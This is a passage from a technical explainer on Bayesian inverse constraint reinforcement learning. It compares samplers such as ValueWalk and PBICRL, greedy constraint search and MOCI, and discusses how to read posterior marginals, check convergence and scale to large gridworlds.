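At 144 states, a thousand effective samples would take nearly three days with PolicyWalk and about 13 minutes with ValueWalk. The middle column shows that better proposals account for a factor of 13 in this difference, and switching from rewards to values accounts for a further factor of 24. ValueWalk's own time hardly increases between 36 and 144 states. Fixed overheads may dominate its running time on such small boards, in which case the trend is a poor guide to much larger ones.

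ValueWalk can't be applied directly to binary indicators. It relies on a prior that gives nonzero density to every reward, such as the bell-shaped prior with a standard deviation of 10 in this experiment. With indicators and a fixed p, the reward correction for each cell must be either 0 or −p. Only 2ⁿ isolated points in the space of values correspond to such rewards, and a chain that moves continuously through that space will never land on one.

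One could replace the two permitted corrections with two narrow bell curves, one centered at 0 and one at −p. The gradient would then exist, but the chain would have to cross a region of low prior density every time it changed a cell's indicator. With p = 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the prior density halfway between the peaks is about 130,000 times lower than at either peak. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it is about half as high as at the peaks, so the chain could cross more easily, but only because the indicators would no longer be clearly binary, since a correction of −2.5 could belong to either curve.

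The alternative is to sample ordinary rewards with ValueWalk and then look for unusually low ones. In the 3-by-3 test, nearly all the posterior probability was on rewards that were lower for the unsafe cell than for the two cells under it, which explains why the demonstrator went around it. But ValueWalk infers every reward from scratch, so its results have the ambiguity that a known nominal reward is meant to remove. For example, the posterior allowed the goal to have a mildly negative reward, because the demonstrator might have gone there to escape even worse rewards elsewhere.

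### Planning before the run

*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) does its planning before the chain starts. The method uses a training set of demonstrations from agents whose rewards are known, simulating them if necessary. To score a proposed reward, the sampler estimates how probable the expert's actions would be from what agents with similar rewards did. It gives more weight to training examples whose rewards are closer to the proposed one and whose states and actions are closer to the expert's. The amount of planning therefore depends on the size of the training set, and running the chain for longer requires no more of it.

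An adaptation to prohibitions would simulate demonstrators under many hypotheses and compare hypotheses by the number of cells on which they differ. This might work for a dozen candidate cells. On a 100-cell board, two random hypotheses differ in about 50 cells, and even the closest of 10,000 random training hypotheses would typically differ from the proposed one in about 31. Behaviour under such a different set of prohibitions helps little in predicting the effect of flipping one cell. Mandyam and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator scales poorly to many dimensions and mention the 100 rewards of a 10-by-10 gridworld as a computational challenge. For larger problems, they describe the reward with a few features instead.

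Some methods are faster because they leave out the transitions as well as the planning. AVRIL, the method in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fits an approximate posterior without sampling and took 43 seconds on the 3-by-3 board. Its standard version isn't given information about how actions lead from one state to another. The demonstrator never entered the unsafe cell, so nothing in the demonstrations changed AVRIL's estimate there, and it rated the cell no lower than most of the others. A version that included the transitions fixed this. Leaving them out is particularly damaging when learning prohibitions, because forbidden cells are usually missing from the demonstrators' paths.

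### Comparing trajectories

Papadimitriou and Brown remove planning from the likelihood altogether. Their method is called Preference-Based Bayesian Inverse Constraint Reinforcement Learning (PBICRL), and it learns from trajectories that someone has ranked. For a pair in which trajectory i ranks above trajectory j, it uses the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(βRᵢ) / (exp(βRᵢ) + exp(βRⱼ)).

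Rᵢ is the average reward per step of trajectory i under the proposed constraints, and β determines how consistently the trajectory with the higher average is preferred. The sampler computes both averages from states already in the record, so it doesn't need to work out what an agent would do anywhere else.

On the nine-cell board, suppose a user ranks the detour 7, 4, 5, 6, 9 above the direct route 7, 8, 9. If nothing is forbidden, both routes earn an average of −1 per move, and the model gives this ranking a probability of 0.5. If cell 8 is forbidden with p = 5, the direct route's average falls to −3.5, and with β = 1 the probability of the ranking rises to 0.92. If cell 5 is forbidden instead, the probability falls to 0.22.

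Comparing every pair of trajectories would be tedious for a user, so PBICRL uses trajectories sorted into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and pairs each trajectory with every trajectory in the other groups. With 100 good and 100 bad trajectories, each proposal requires 10,000 comparisons, regardless of the number of states.

Papadimitriou and Brown timed PBICRL and Inverse Constraint Learning (ICL) on two simulated running robots, HalfCheetah and Ant. ICL alternates between updating the constraint and learning a new policy. HalfCheetah incurred a penalty of 50, and Ant a penalty of 100, whenever the robot was beyond a certain point on the track. The figures are averages over five runs.

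| Task | PBICRL, seconds | ICL, seconds | PBICRL, squared error | ICL, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,298 | 20,650 | 0.073 | 69.74 |
| Ant | 3,165 | 22,703 | 0.20 | 103.37 |

PBICRL was therefore six to seven times faster, somewhat less than the "order of magnitude" that Papadimitriou and Brown claim. On HalfCheetah, where the true position of the constraint was 8, PBICRL's estimate was typically off by about 0.3 and ICL's by more than 8. ICL tended to place the constraint close to where the robots started.

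The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because the two methods had different data. PBICRL received 100 good and 100 bad trajectories, with labels, while ICL received 200 good ones, some of which violated the constraint. Labelled violations reveal a lot about where a boundary lies, so part of PBICRL's advantage probably comes from the labels.

With only 20 trajectories per group, PBICRL's squared error on HalfCheetah averaged 50.68, with a standard deviation of 98.68. One would expect figures like these if one run in five had a very large error and the others had small ones. With 50 trajectories per group, the average fell to 0.13.

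These experiments also don't measure how much time PBICRL would save over BICRL. ICL is a different kind of algorithm. Both tasks are continuous, with one boundary to find along one axis, whereas a 100-cell board has 100 separate indicators. Faster proposals also would not help a chain that gets stuck between two explanations.

PBICRL needs further computation if some violations are much worse than others. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the order of two trajectories, so Papadimitriou and Brown add a margin by which the better one must outscore the other. In the task with a moving point, the user stated that the gap between the bad and very bad groups was about four times the gap between the good and bad ones. Papadimitriou and Brown ran the inference with several candidate sets of margins and kept the set that came closest to this ratio. The inferred penalties improved significantly, but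 each candidate set required another run of the sampler.

Forming every pair also causes a problem for anyone who wants the marginals. The likelihood treats all 10,000 comparisons as independent, but they come from only 200 trajectories, each of which appears in 100 pairs. One mislabelled trajectory therefore counts against the right hypothesis 100 times. The most probable hypothesis may still be correct, but the posterior will usually look more certain than the data justify.

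PBICRL differs from BICRL most in the evidence it needs. It needs bad trajectories, so someone has to break the rules, or simulate breaking them, and someone has to label the results. BICRL can learn from the detour alone because planning supplies the comparison, but PBICRL would need a second trajectory to compare it with. If no ranked trajectory enters a cell, flipping that cell's indicator leaves PBICRL's likelihood unchanged, however attractive a route through the cell would have been.

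## Reading the samples

A run produces a list of sampled hypotheses, each with its own penalty. On a 100-cell board, 10,000 samples contain a million zeros and ones. A user usually wants to know something much simpler, such as whether cell 8 is forbidden or whether a robot may take a certain route.

### One best hypothesis, or a probability for each cell

The MAP estimate is the sampled hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Averaging the sampled vectors instead gives the share of samples that forbid each cell, which estimates the cell's marginal. Liu and colleagues define both summaries for BICRL and call the average the expected a posteriori estimate. Each sample has its own penalty p, so the average also accounts for uncertainty about p.

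In the three-route example, the MAP estimate after one trip through B is 101, which forbids A and D. Its posterior probability is 0.44, compared with 0.39 for 100, which forbids only A. The MAP estimate lists D as forbidden even though D's marginal is only 0.54, and it has a 0.56 probability of being wrong about at least one state.

The MAP estimate has the best chance of getting every cell right. Marking a cell as forbidden when its marginal is above one half minimizes the average number of wrong cells. The two rules agree in this example, but on a large board there is almost no chance of getting every cell right, so there is little reason to use the MAP estimate.

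Suppose there are 60 cells, each as uninformative as D is when nothing else is forbidden. Forbidding any one of them multiplies the likelihood by 1.016, whatever the status of the others. With a uniform prior, the MAP estimate forbids all 60, although each cell's marginal probability of being forbidden is 0.504 and we should expect only about 30 to be forbidden. The chain wouldn't find this estimate. The most probable of 10,000 independent samples would typically forbid about 45 of the 60 cells, and another run would forbid a different set of about 45.

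The MAP estimate can also change abruptly with the prior. If each cell in the three-route example has a prior probability of 0.1 of being forbidden, the MAP estimate is 000, which forbids nothing and has posterior probability 0.50. The marginal for A is still 0.45, so a user who saw only the MAP estimate would not know that A was nearly as likely to be forbidden as not.

### Averaging and rounding

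The same choice arises when a chain samples rewards. According to *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Ramachandran and Amir averaged the sampled reward functions, whereas Choi and Kim (2011) used the MAP estimate. The argument for MAP is that the posterior mean includes reward functions under which the expert made a mistake. Each may be improbable, but together they can shift the mean so far that the expert's behaviour is no longer optimal under it.

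The reward functions that make the expert's behaviour optimal don't cause this problem. For a fixed policy, values are linear in the rewards, so a policy that is optimal under two reward functions is also optimal under their average.

With indicators, the average works quite well as a reward. In the two-cell example, a demonstrator avoids a shortcut through x and y. With a prior probability of 0.05 for each cell, both marginals are 0.42 after one detour. If the penalty for entering each cell is 0.42 × 5, the shortcut's total reward is −2 − 4.2 = −6.2, slightly worse than the detour's −6, so a planner using the average still takes the detour. For a fixed p, these fractional penalties always give a route its correct expected reward.

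Rounding the marginals can produce an improbable hypothesis. After one detour or three, exactly one of the two cells is probably forbidden. But after one detour, both marginals are below one half, so rounding allows both cells, a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.18. After three detours, both marginals are 0.53, so rounding forbids both cells, a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 0.06.

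The argument for MAP therefore applies more to rounded marginals than to the average itself. The MAP estimate is at least a hypothesis that explains the detours. But "only x" and "only y" are tied, so the program reports whichever it stored first, and the user can't see that there was a tie.

### Choosing a threshold

One half is the right threshold only if both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose entering a forbidden cell is nine times as bad as needlessly avoiding an allowed one. If a cell's marginal is m, allowing it has an expected loss of 9m and forbidding it has an expected loss of 1 − m, so forbidding it is better when m is above 0.1. In the three-route example with a uniform prior, an agent using this threshold avoids A and D and goes through B, whose marginal is 0.07.

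Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) likewise point out in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners want a measure of confidence in a constraint before they use it. When marginals provide that measure, it depends partly on the prior. With a uniform prior, a threshold of 0.1 forbids every cell that the demonstrations give no information about, so the agent can go only where the demonstrators went. With a prior of 0.05, the same threshold allows all of those cells.

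It helps to report the factor by which the demonstrations change each cell's odds of being forbidden, because this factor depends much less on the prior than the marginal does. Under the uniform prior, one trip through B multiplies the odds that A is forbidden by 8.2 and the odds for D by 1.19. With a prior of 0.1 per cell, the factors are 7.3 and 1.07.

### Cells that depend on one another

A robot considering a route needs the probability that every cell on it is allowed, and the marginals alone don't determine that probability. In the two-cell example with a uniform prior, each cell has a 0.70 marginal probability of being forbidden after one observed detour. Treating the cells as independent gives a probability of 0.30 × 0.30, or 9%, that both are allowed. That is about 13 times the correct figure of 0.7%, which is so low because a demonstrator who could use the shortcut freely would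 almost never take the detour.

The user can get the correct figure directly from the stored samples by counting those in which both c(x) and c(y) are 0 and dividing by the total. With 1,000 independent samples, about seven would qualify, and the standard error would be 0.27 percentage points. That many samples is enough to distinguish 0.7% from 9%, but a precise estimate of a rare event needs a longer run.

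The samples also show how an answer about one cell would affect another. If someone confirms that x is allowed, we can keep only the samples with c(x) = 0, and the probability that y is forbidden rises from 0.70 to 0.98. Asking about x is therefore useful even if we only want to know about y, which we couldn't see from the marginals alone.

Some approximate methods lose this information. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) proposes a variational method, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. For each action in each state, a neural network outputs a separate Beta distribution (a distribution over numbers between 0 and 1) for how permissible the action is. This works in large continuous spaces, but separate distributions cannot represent "either x or y". Even if they gave both cells the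 right marginals, they would still put the chance of an open shortcut at 9%.

### Checking that the chain has run long enough

All these summaries assume that the samples represent the posterior. Successive samples are correlated, so their number overstates how much information they carry. For N samples, the effective sample size is

N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

where ρₖ is the correlation between values k samples apart. If every ρₖ is zero, all N samples count in full.

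Each summary has its own effective sample size. In the two-cell example after three detours, on a 100-cell board with a prior of 0.05 per cell and p fixed at 5, the chain produces the equivalent of one independent draw of c(x) about every 1,400 iterations. A run of 200,000 iterations gives the equivalent of about 140 independent draws, so the standard error of x's marginal is about four percentage points. For a cell unaffected by the demonstrations, the same run gives the equivalent of more than a thousand. A program should therefore report the smallest effective sample size among the cells that matter, rather than the average.

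An effective sample size estimated from a single run may not show that the chain missed an explanation. In the earlier case where the prior allows at most one of x and y to be forbidden, a run of 200,000 iterations that starts at "only x" has about a 75% chance of never crossing to "only y". If it never crosses, its samples give no sign that y might be the forbidden cell instead. A plot of the log-likelihood wouldn't help either, because both explanations fit equally well.

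Running several chains from different starting points is a better check. If each of four chains is equally likely to settle on x or y, the probability that they all settle on the same cell is one in eight. With eight chains, it is one in 128. If some chains give x a marginal near 1 and others near 0, they have not mixed. Averaging them is unsafe because the proportion of chains at each explanation reflects where they started and will match the posterior only by luck. The sampler needs either a much longer run or a better move, such as a swap.

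Small disagreements between chains are normal. If two chains each have an effective sample size of 1,000, the difference between their estimates of one marginal has a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points. With 100 uncertain cells, the largest difference would typically be about six points even if both chains were sampling correctly.

Comparing the sampler's estimates with exact enumeration detects mistakes in the program. On a 3-by-3 board with p fixed, a computer can calculate the exact marginals from all 512 hypotheses. The sampler's estimates should match these to within sampling error.

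This test can catch mistakes that produce plausible results. A common one is to store a hypothesis only when the chain accepts a proposal, instead of storing the current hypothesis again after a rejection. In the three-route example, this changes the marginals from 0.89, 0.07 and 0.54 to 0.83, 0.08 and 0.53. The error isn't obvious from these numbers, but with 10,000 effective samples, the figure for A is about 20 standard errors from the exact value. Comparing several chains would not reveal the error, because they would all converge to the same wrong values. However, passing the test on nine cells doesn't show that the chain will mix on a hundred.

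### Adding one prohibition at a time

A method that returns a single set avoids most of this checking. Scobee and Sastry's greedy search starts with no prohibitions. In each round, it computes how an agent would behave under the prohibitions found so far and what share of its trips would enter each candidate state. Among the candidates that no demonstrator entered, it forbids the one that the largest share of trips would enter. The same calculation covers forbidden actions and features, so the search can compare all three on one scale.

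The reason for choosing the largest share is that an absolute prohibition on a state removes every trip through it, which makes the remaining trips more probable. If a prohibition removes a share q of the expected trips, it multiplies the probability of each demonstration by 1 / (1 − q).

In each round, this search computes the shares for every candidate with one planning run and one pass forward through time. It therefore needs six planning runs to find five prohibitions and decide to stop, while a Markov chain may need thousands for the same task.

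Scobee and Sastry derive a guarantee for their greedy search by comparing it with maximum coverage, the problem of picking a few sets that together cover as much as possible. After i rounds, the prohibitions the search has chosen remove at least a fraction 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ of the probability that the best set of i prohibitions would remove. This fraction is 1 for one prohibition, 0.75 for two, and never below 0.63.

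The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the best pair of prohibitions removes 99.9% of expected trips, it makes each demonstration 1,000 times as probable. The greedy pair is then guaranteed to remove only 74.9% at least, which makes each demonstration about four times as probable. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that any of the chosen states is really forbidden.

The search also needs a stopping rule, or it would go on forbidding unvisited states. Scobee and Sastry stop when the next prohibition would reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence by 0.1 or less. This divergence measures how far the predicted distribution of trips is from the observed one. The reduction equals the average gain in log-probability per demonstration, or −log(1 − q), so the search adds only prohibitions that remove more than 9.5% of the expected trips.

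In the three-route example, forbidding A gives a gain of 2.02. Once A is forbidden, D would take 12% of trips, so forbidding D as well gives a gain of 0.127. This is just above the threshold, so the search forbids both cells after a single trip through B. It returns the same answer after 25 such trips, because the threshold depends on the distribution of the demonstrations, not their number. But D's marginal rises from 0.54 after one trip to 0.95 after 25, so readers can use it to tell a guess from a well-supported conclusion.

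Scobee and Sastry chose this rule because the total probability of a set of demonstrations falls as the set grows. But the rule makes the search lenient with few demonstrations and strict with many. A gain of 0.1 in log-likelihood per demonstration multiplies the total likelihood by only 1.1 for one demonstration, but by about 22,000 for a hundred.

Suppose 5% of trips would normally enter a certain cell, but none of 100 demonstrations does. The gain is 0.051 per demonstration, so the search doesn't report the cell. But the demonstrations are 169 times as probable if the cell is forbidden, so even a prior probability of 0.05 that it is forbidden rises to a posterior probability of 0.90.

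Scobee and Sastry's search on a 9-by-9 gridworld found a forbidden feature, then a forbidden action and then forbidden states. These matched the true constraints, except for the diagonal move that the search missed. They also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over ten sets of demonstrations for each setting. The search returned more false prohibitions when the threshold was lower and fewer when there were more demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted trips could match the observed ones closely even though many of the prohibitions were false. A good fit to few demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the prohibitions are correct.

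In the experiment with human walkers, the search used a single threshold and missed some obstacle cells because the prohibitions it had already found made walkers unlikely to enter them anyway. Scobee and Sastry say that finding these cells would require a lower threshold, which could also produce more false prohibitions. Marginals would not settle which of these cells are forbidden, but they would show a user that some are much less certain than others.

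### Several kinds of demonstrator

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) extends this search to demonstrators who share the same prohibitions but have different preferences. Its method, MOCI, does not require known rewards. It repeatedly estimates which kind of demonstrator produced each trajectory, fits reward weights for each kind, and adds prohibitions greedily.

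In one test on a 6-by-6 grid, ten trajectories came from a demonstrator who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks. Neither could enter water, so MOCI correctly identified the water cells as forbidden, but it also forbade several ordinary cells that neither had visited. Shah and colleagues attribute these errors to limited coverage and call choosing the threshold "arguably the most critical step". A threshold that is too low makes MOCI forbid cells the demonstrators merely disliked, while one that is too high makes it miss real obstacles. They suggest values between 0.01 and 2. In the three-route example, 0.1 would forbid both A and D, and 0.5 would forbid only A.

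Like Scobee and Sastry's search, MOCI can mark only states that no demonstrator visited, so a single mistaken step into a water cell would prevent it from marking that cell. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle rules that people occasionally break.

MOCI was compared with two earlier methods, MLCI and ICRL, on a 5-by-5 grid. MLCI is McPherson and colleagues' version of the greedy search, and ICRL learns the constraint with a neural network.

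| Method | Mean squared error of the constraints | Running time, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| MOCI | 0.027 | 0.69 |
| MLCI | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| ICRL | 0.36 | 8.90 |

When a method labels each cell 0 or 1, its mean squared error is the share of cells it gets wrong. On average, MOCI therefore got less than one cell in 25 wrong, and MLCI got about six in 25 wrong.

Most of MOCI's advantage over MLCI probably doesn't come from modelling different preferences. In another experiment, they ran MOCI on 50 sets of demonstrations, once with two kinds of demonstrator and once with only one. The error was 0.023 with two kinds and 0.027 with one, and in both cases it varied by more than 0.03 between sets. Even without separate preferences, MOCI was about as accurate as in the main comparison. Its advantage may come instead from the reward that MLCI used, since MLCI takes the reward as given and can't correct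 it.

False positive rates are also hard to compare between papers. Scobee and Sastry report the share of prohibitions returned by the search that are false. Shah and colleagues report a false positive rate of about 2%, which appears to be the share of allowed cells that MOCI wrongly forbids. MOCI's reported precision of 0.87 means that about 13% of its returned prohibitions are false, which is the figure to compare with Scobee and Sastry's.

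### What counts as accurate

Scoring an inferred constraint requires knowing the true one, which is rarely possible with real demonstrators. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues therefore adds known constraints to simulated tasks and trains experts to obey them. Most of the tasks are continuous, but the benchmark also includes 7-by-7 gridworlds, where one can draw the recovered constraint cell by cell. For the gridworlds, Liu and colleagues train the expert by policy iteration with a Lagrange multiplier. The program then records whether each trajectory broke the constraint, so users can choose to include violations in the demonstrations.

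The benchmark scores a constraint by training a new agent to obey it, then measuring the rate of violations and the reward earned before the first one. Hugessen and colleagues also reported these two measures. They are sensible for someone who only wants a safe agent in the same environment, but they can miss errors in the constraint. In the two-cell example, suppose y is forbidden but a method marks only x as forbidden. The new agent avoids the shortcut and gets a perfect score. The mistake would matter only in a task where some route passes through y but not x.

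Measuring error cell by cell would detect this mistake, but it can favour probabilities over yes/no answers. If D's marginal of 0.54 is correct, labelling D as forbidden gives an expected squared error of 0.46, whereas reporting 0.54 gives 0.25. A method that returns marginals can therefore score better than one that returns a set, even if both have learned the same thing.

Papadimitriou and colleagues' claim that BICRL is more accurate than earlier methods is plausible, since BICRL tolerates imperfect demonstrators. But an advantage in squared error would mean less if it came from comparing BICRL's marginals with other methods' yes/no answers. Comparing rounded answers would be fairer in this respect, though it would ignore the information about uncertainty that is the main reason to sample.

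One could check the marginals' calibration on many simulated boards with known prohibitions, where about 70% of the cells with marginals near 0.7 should be forbidden. If the simulation draws the prohibitions from the sampler's prior and generates the demonstrations with its likelihood, exact marginals will be calibrated, so a failure points to a program error or poor mixing. A more demanding test uses demonstrators who plan differently than the model assumes, as people do, because the marginals could then be confidently wrong even if the chain has mixed perfectly.

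## What happens as the number of states grows

On a large board, a map of marginals may show hundreds of cells with values scattered around the prior. The chain may have proposed those cells too rarely, or the demonstrations may contain no evidence about them. These problems look alike on the map, and both get worse as the board grows, but running the chain longer fixes only the first.

The table compares three boards after 10,000 flip proposals and one demonstration, a shortest path from corner to corner without diagonal moves. The standard errors are for a cell that the demonstration doesn't affect, with a uniform prior.

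| Board | Proposals per cell | Standard error of the marginal | Cells on the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 | 100 | 0.05 | 19 of 100 (19%) |
| 20 by 20 | 25 | 0.10 | 39 of 400 (10%) |
| 50 by 50 | 4 | 0.25 | 99 of 2,500 (4%) |

### Too few proposals

If a cell's true marginal is m, the standard error of its estimate is

√(m(1 − m) / effective sample size).

For a cell with no evidence and a uniform prior, the chain accepts every flip, and the effective sample size is almost exactly the number of times the chain proposed flipping that cell. With a prior of 0.05 per cell, the chain rejects most proposals to forbid a cell, so the effective sample size is about half as large.

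On the 50-by-50 board, the sampler never selects 1.8% of the cells, or about 46. Each keeps its starting value, so its estimated marginal is exactly 0 or 1. If the chain starts from random indicators, about 23 of these cells will look certain to be forbidden, and if it starts from the empty set, all of them will look certain to be allowed. The effective sample size does not reveal this, because the correlations of a constant are undefined.

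Cells with a few proposals can be misleading too. If the true marginal of every unvisited cell is 0.5, then after a random start and 10,000 flips, about 4% of these cells (roughly 100) will have an estimate above 0.9 and will by chance appear to be forbidden.

Small test boards don't have this problem. The gridworlds in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues have 49 cells, so 10,000 flips would give each cell about 204 proposals. Good results on boards that small are weak evidence that the method would work on a board with thousands of cells.

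For the same precision, computation grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so a 50-by-50 board takes about 625 times as much computation as a 10-by-10 board. PolicyWalk's timings in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* fit this rule fairly well overall. Going from 9 states to 144, a 16-fold increase, multiplied its time per effective sample by 287, compared with 256 under the rule.

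### Too little evidence

As the board gets wider, a demonstrated path covers a smaller share of it, because the path's length grows with the width while the number of cells grows with the width squared. The demonstration also provides no evidence about the indicators of the start and goal cells, since every route includes both.

On an open board, a demonstration also provides little evidence about unvisited cells, because a corner-to-corner trip rarely requires entering any particular one. A 10-by-10 board has 48,620 shortest routes between opposite corners. If the demonstrator chooses among them at random, even a cell in the middle of the board is on only 33% of them. Forbidding that cell makes a route that avoids it about 1.5 times as probable, assuming all other cells are allowed. On a 50-by-50 board, these figures fall to 16% and 1.2. With a uniform prior, the middle cell's marginal probability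 of being forbidden would then rise only from 0.5 to 0.54, and running the chain longer would not raise it further.

Repeated trips between the same two opposite corners provide some evidence about the middle of the board but almost none about the other two corners. On the 50-by-50 board, each of those other corners is on only one of about 2.5 × 10²⁸ shortest routes. Even with deliberately chosen routes, visiting every cell would take at least 50 trips, because each shortest route includes only one of the 50 cells on the diagonal joining those two corners.

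A trip with a better start and goal can be much more informative. On the nine-cell board, the start and goal are on either side of cell 8. Suppose each move costs 1, there is no discounting, and p = 5. If we count only the direct route and the detour, forbidding cell 8 raises the probability of the detour from 0.12 to 0.95. Observing one trip that takes the detour therefore multiplies the odds that cell 8 is forbidden by about 8.

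### Telling the two problems apart

Comparing runs from different starting points also helps distinguish too few proposals from missing evidence. Differences in the marginals caused by too few proposals should shrink as the runs get longer. Where evidence is missing, the runs will agree more and more closely on values near the prior. Changing the prior also tests for missing evidence, since the marginal of a cell with no evidence changes with it.

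The sampler can also get this information without any extra planning. Each time it proposes a flip, it compares two hypotheses that differ in one cell. Let r be the posterior probability of the hypothesis that forbids the cell, divided by that of the one that allows it. Given the other indicators and p, the probability that the cell is forbidden is then

r / (1 + r).

Averaging this over all the proposals for a cell estimates the cell's marginal, usually more precisely than counting how often the stored samples forbid it. If there is no evidence about a cell and the prior is uniform, r is 1, so a single proposal gives the correct value, 0.5. On the 50-by-50 board, the scattered values would mostly disappear, and the program could leave the 46 cells that were never proposed blank.

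Dividing r by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio for the flip. If this ratio is close to 1 at every proposal, there is probably little evidence about the cell. If it varies widely, the cell's marginal depends on other cells, and the chain has to visit enough combinations of them. In the two-cell example after three detours, with a prior of 0.05, r for cell y is 0.13 when x is forbidden and about 3,500 when x is allowed. A chain stuck at "only x" would produce only the low value, so averaging does not solve the problem of barriers between explanations.

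A program can also visit every cell in order and use r to set each one to forbidden with probability r / (1 + r), a method called Gibbs sampling. Proposing to flip each cell in order can make unrelated cells look linked. With a uniform prior and no evidence, every flip is accepted, so two cells that start with the same value also match after every full pass.

### Asking for more informative demonstrations

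When evidence is missing, the user needs new demonstrations, and the existing samples can help choose them. For each possible start and goal, a program can predict the demonstrator's route under many sampled hypotheses. A demonstration would reveal little if all the hypotheses predict the same route, but it will rule out many of them if half predict a direct route and half a detour.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* develops the idea for continuous spaces. Its algorithm draws several complete constraint functions from the posterior. It finds the point on each sampled forbidden region's boundary where the posterior is most uncertain. It then chooses a start and goal for which an efficient route should touch the boundary near that point, and requests a demonstration between them. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle and a quadcopter, and on a real robot arm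 with seven joints, the algorithm recovered constraints more accurately than a random-sampling baseline.

The user also has to decide when to stop collecting demonstrations, and Liu and colleagues suggest using the method by Subramanian and colleagues. The user chooses a confidence level, and the method returns a constraint that, with that confidence, should be at least as restrictive as the true one. If an agent obeying this constraint performs too poorly, more demonstrations may allow a looser constraint at the same confidence level. Confidence about the constraint is more useful here than precise marginals, because a marginal of 0.50 doesn't help the user choose a route even if its standard error is tiny.

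### Dividing the board into regions

Papadimitriou and colleagues say that Hierarchical BICRL, which infers constraints region by region and combines the results, is accurate and computationally efficient. *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a Berkeley thesis, repeats the claim.

Sampling takes less computation when the board is split into regions. In a simple version, a 20-by-20 board is divided into four 10-by-10 regions, the demonstrations are cut wherever they cross a border, and a separate chain runs in each region. For the same number of proposals per cell, the full board takes about 16 times as much computation as one 10-by-10 board, whereas the four regions together take four times as much. The four chains can also run at the same time. Cutting the demonstrations is not a problem in itself, because the likelihood has a separate factor for each recorded action.

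Splitting the states into regions is difficult because each action probability depends on what the demonstrator expects to happen later, possibly in another region. In the two-cell example, suppose a border separates x from y, and the demonstrator is on x's side when choosing between the shortcut and the detour. With a prior of 0.05 and p = 5, the correct marginal probability after three detours is 0.53 for each cell.

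Planning within x's region requires a value for crossing the border at each point. If the sampler calculates these values as though nothing beyond the border were forbidden, only a ban on x can explain the detours, and x's marginal rises to 0.9997. In the data for the other region, the demonstrator arrives by the detour and continues normally, so y's marginal stays at 0.05. If y is the forbidden cell, the combined map misses it and marks x as forbidden with near certainty.

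The sampler could instead treat the point where the demonstrator left the region as the goal for that region. The route to that exit then appears sensible, and both marginals stay at 0.05. This avoids the false certainty about x, but it discards the evidence that the shortcut is blocked.

This problem does not arise if a region has only one exit. Without discounting, everything beyond the exit adds the same value to every route out of the region, so it cancels out of the action probabilities. Dividing a building into rooms with one door each is therefore much safer than dividing an open floor into squares. On an open floor, overlapping regions would help if the overlap contained all the cells that might explain a detour. A user could also start a chain on the full board from the combined estimate, using the full likelihood. This chain could correct mistakes at the borders, but each proposal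 would again require planning over the whole board.

*Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* divides the demonstration, rather than the map, into a sequence of subtasks, each with its own goal and active constraints. The number of subtasks adapts to the complexity of the demonstration. This suits a rule such as "keep the cup upright while it is full", which a forbidden-state indicator could express only if the state included whether the cup was full.

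### One indicator for many states

Giving several states the same indicator also makes the problem smaller. Papadimitriou and Brown illustrate this on a 3-by-3 board with grey, orange and red cells, using one feature per colour. This gives three indicators instead of nine, and 8 hypotheses instead of 512. With the same three colours, a 50-by-50 board would still have 8 hypotheses, and 10,000 flips would give each indicator about 3,333 proposals.

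Sharing an indicator also spreads evidence to cells the demonstrators had no reason to enter. In the three-route example, D's marginal is 0.54 after one trip through B. If A and D are both red and share an indicator, D's marginal rises to 0.90, almost entirely because the demonstrator avoided A. The increase is justified if the rule is about red cells, but if A was forbidden because of a hole in the floor, the sampler wrongly extends the ban to D.

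Features can also make the true prohibition impossible to express. Suppose all cells on the nine-cell board are grey except cell 5, which is orange, and only cell 8 is forbidden. The sampler can forbid grey cells, orange cells, both or neither. None of these options explains the detour through cells 4, 5 and 6, because forbidding grey cells penalizes the detour more than the direct route, and forbidding orange cells penalizes only the detour. If we count only these two routes and use a uniform prior and the same costs as before, the posterior probability that nothing is forbidden is 98%.

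A longer run would only confirm this figure. To detect the mistake, the user has to compare the demonstrations with the behaviour that the sampled hypotheses predict. If nothing were forbidden, the demonstrator would take the detour on 12% of trips, so ten detours in a row would be a clear sign that the model lacks a feature.

One solution is to keep the feature indicators and add an indicator with a low prior probability for each state. If cell 8 has a prior of 0.01, its marginal rises to about 0.07 after one detour and 0.84 after three. However, the number of indicators again grows with the board, so the sampler should probably propose the feature indicators more often than the others.

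Someone also has to supply the features. Papadimitriou and Brown leave learning them to future work, and suggest unsupervised learning or human guidance for tasks with many dimensions. Until that works well, using fewer indicators depends on a person knowing which properties of a state the rules might refer to.

### Skipping cells that could not matter

If the demonstrations cover only part of a large board, the sampler can restrict its flips to cells that might have affected the demonstrators' choices. Suppose a start and goal are 10 moves apart in the same row, well away from the edges of a 50-by-50 board, and the demonstrator takes 12 moves. Only 95 cells are on any route of 16 moves or fewer. A route through any other cell takes at least 18 moves, so the demonstrator would hardly ever choose it while the 12-move route was allowed. If the sampler proposes 10,000 flips, each of the 95 cells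 gets about 105 of them, compared with four if the flips are spread over the whole board.

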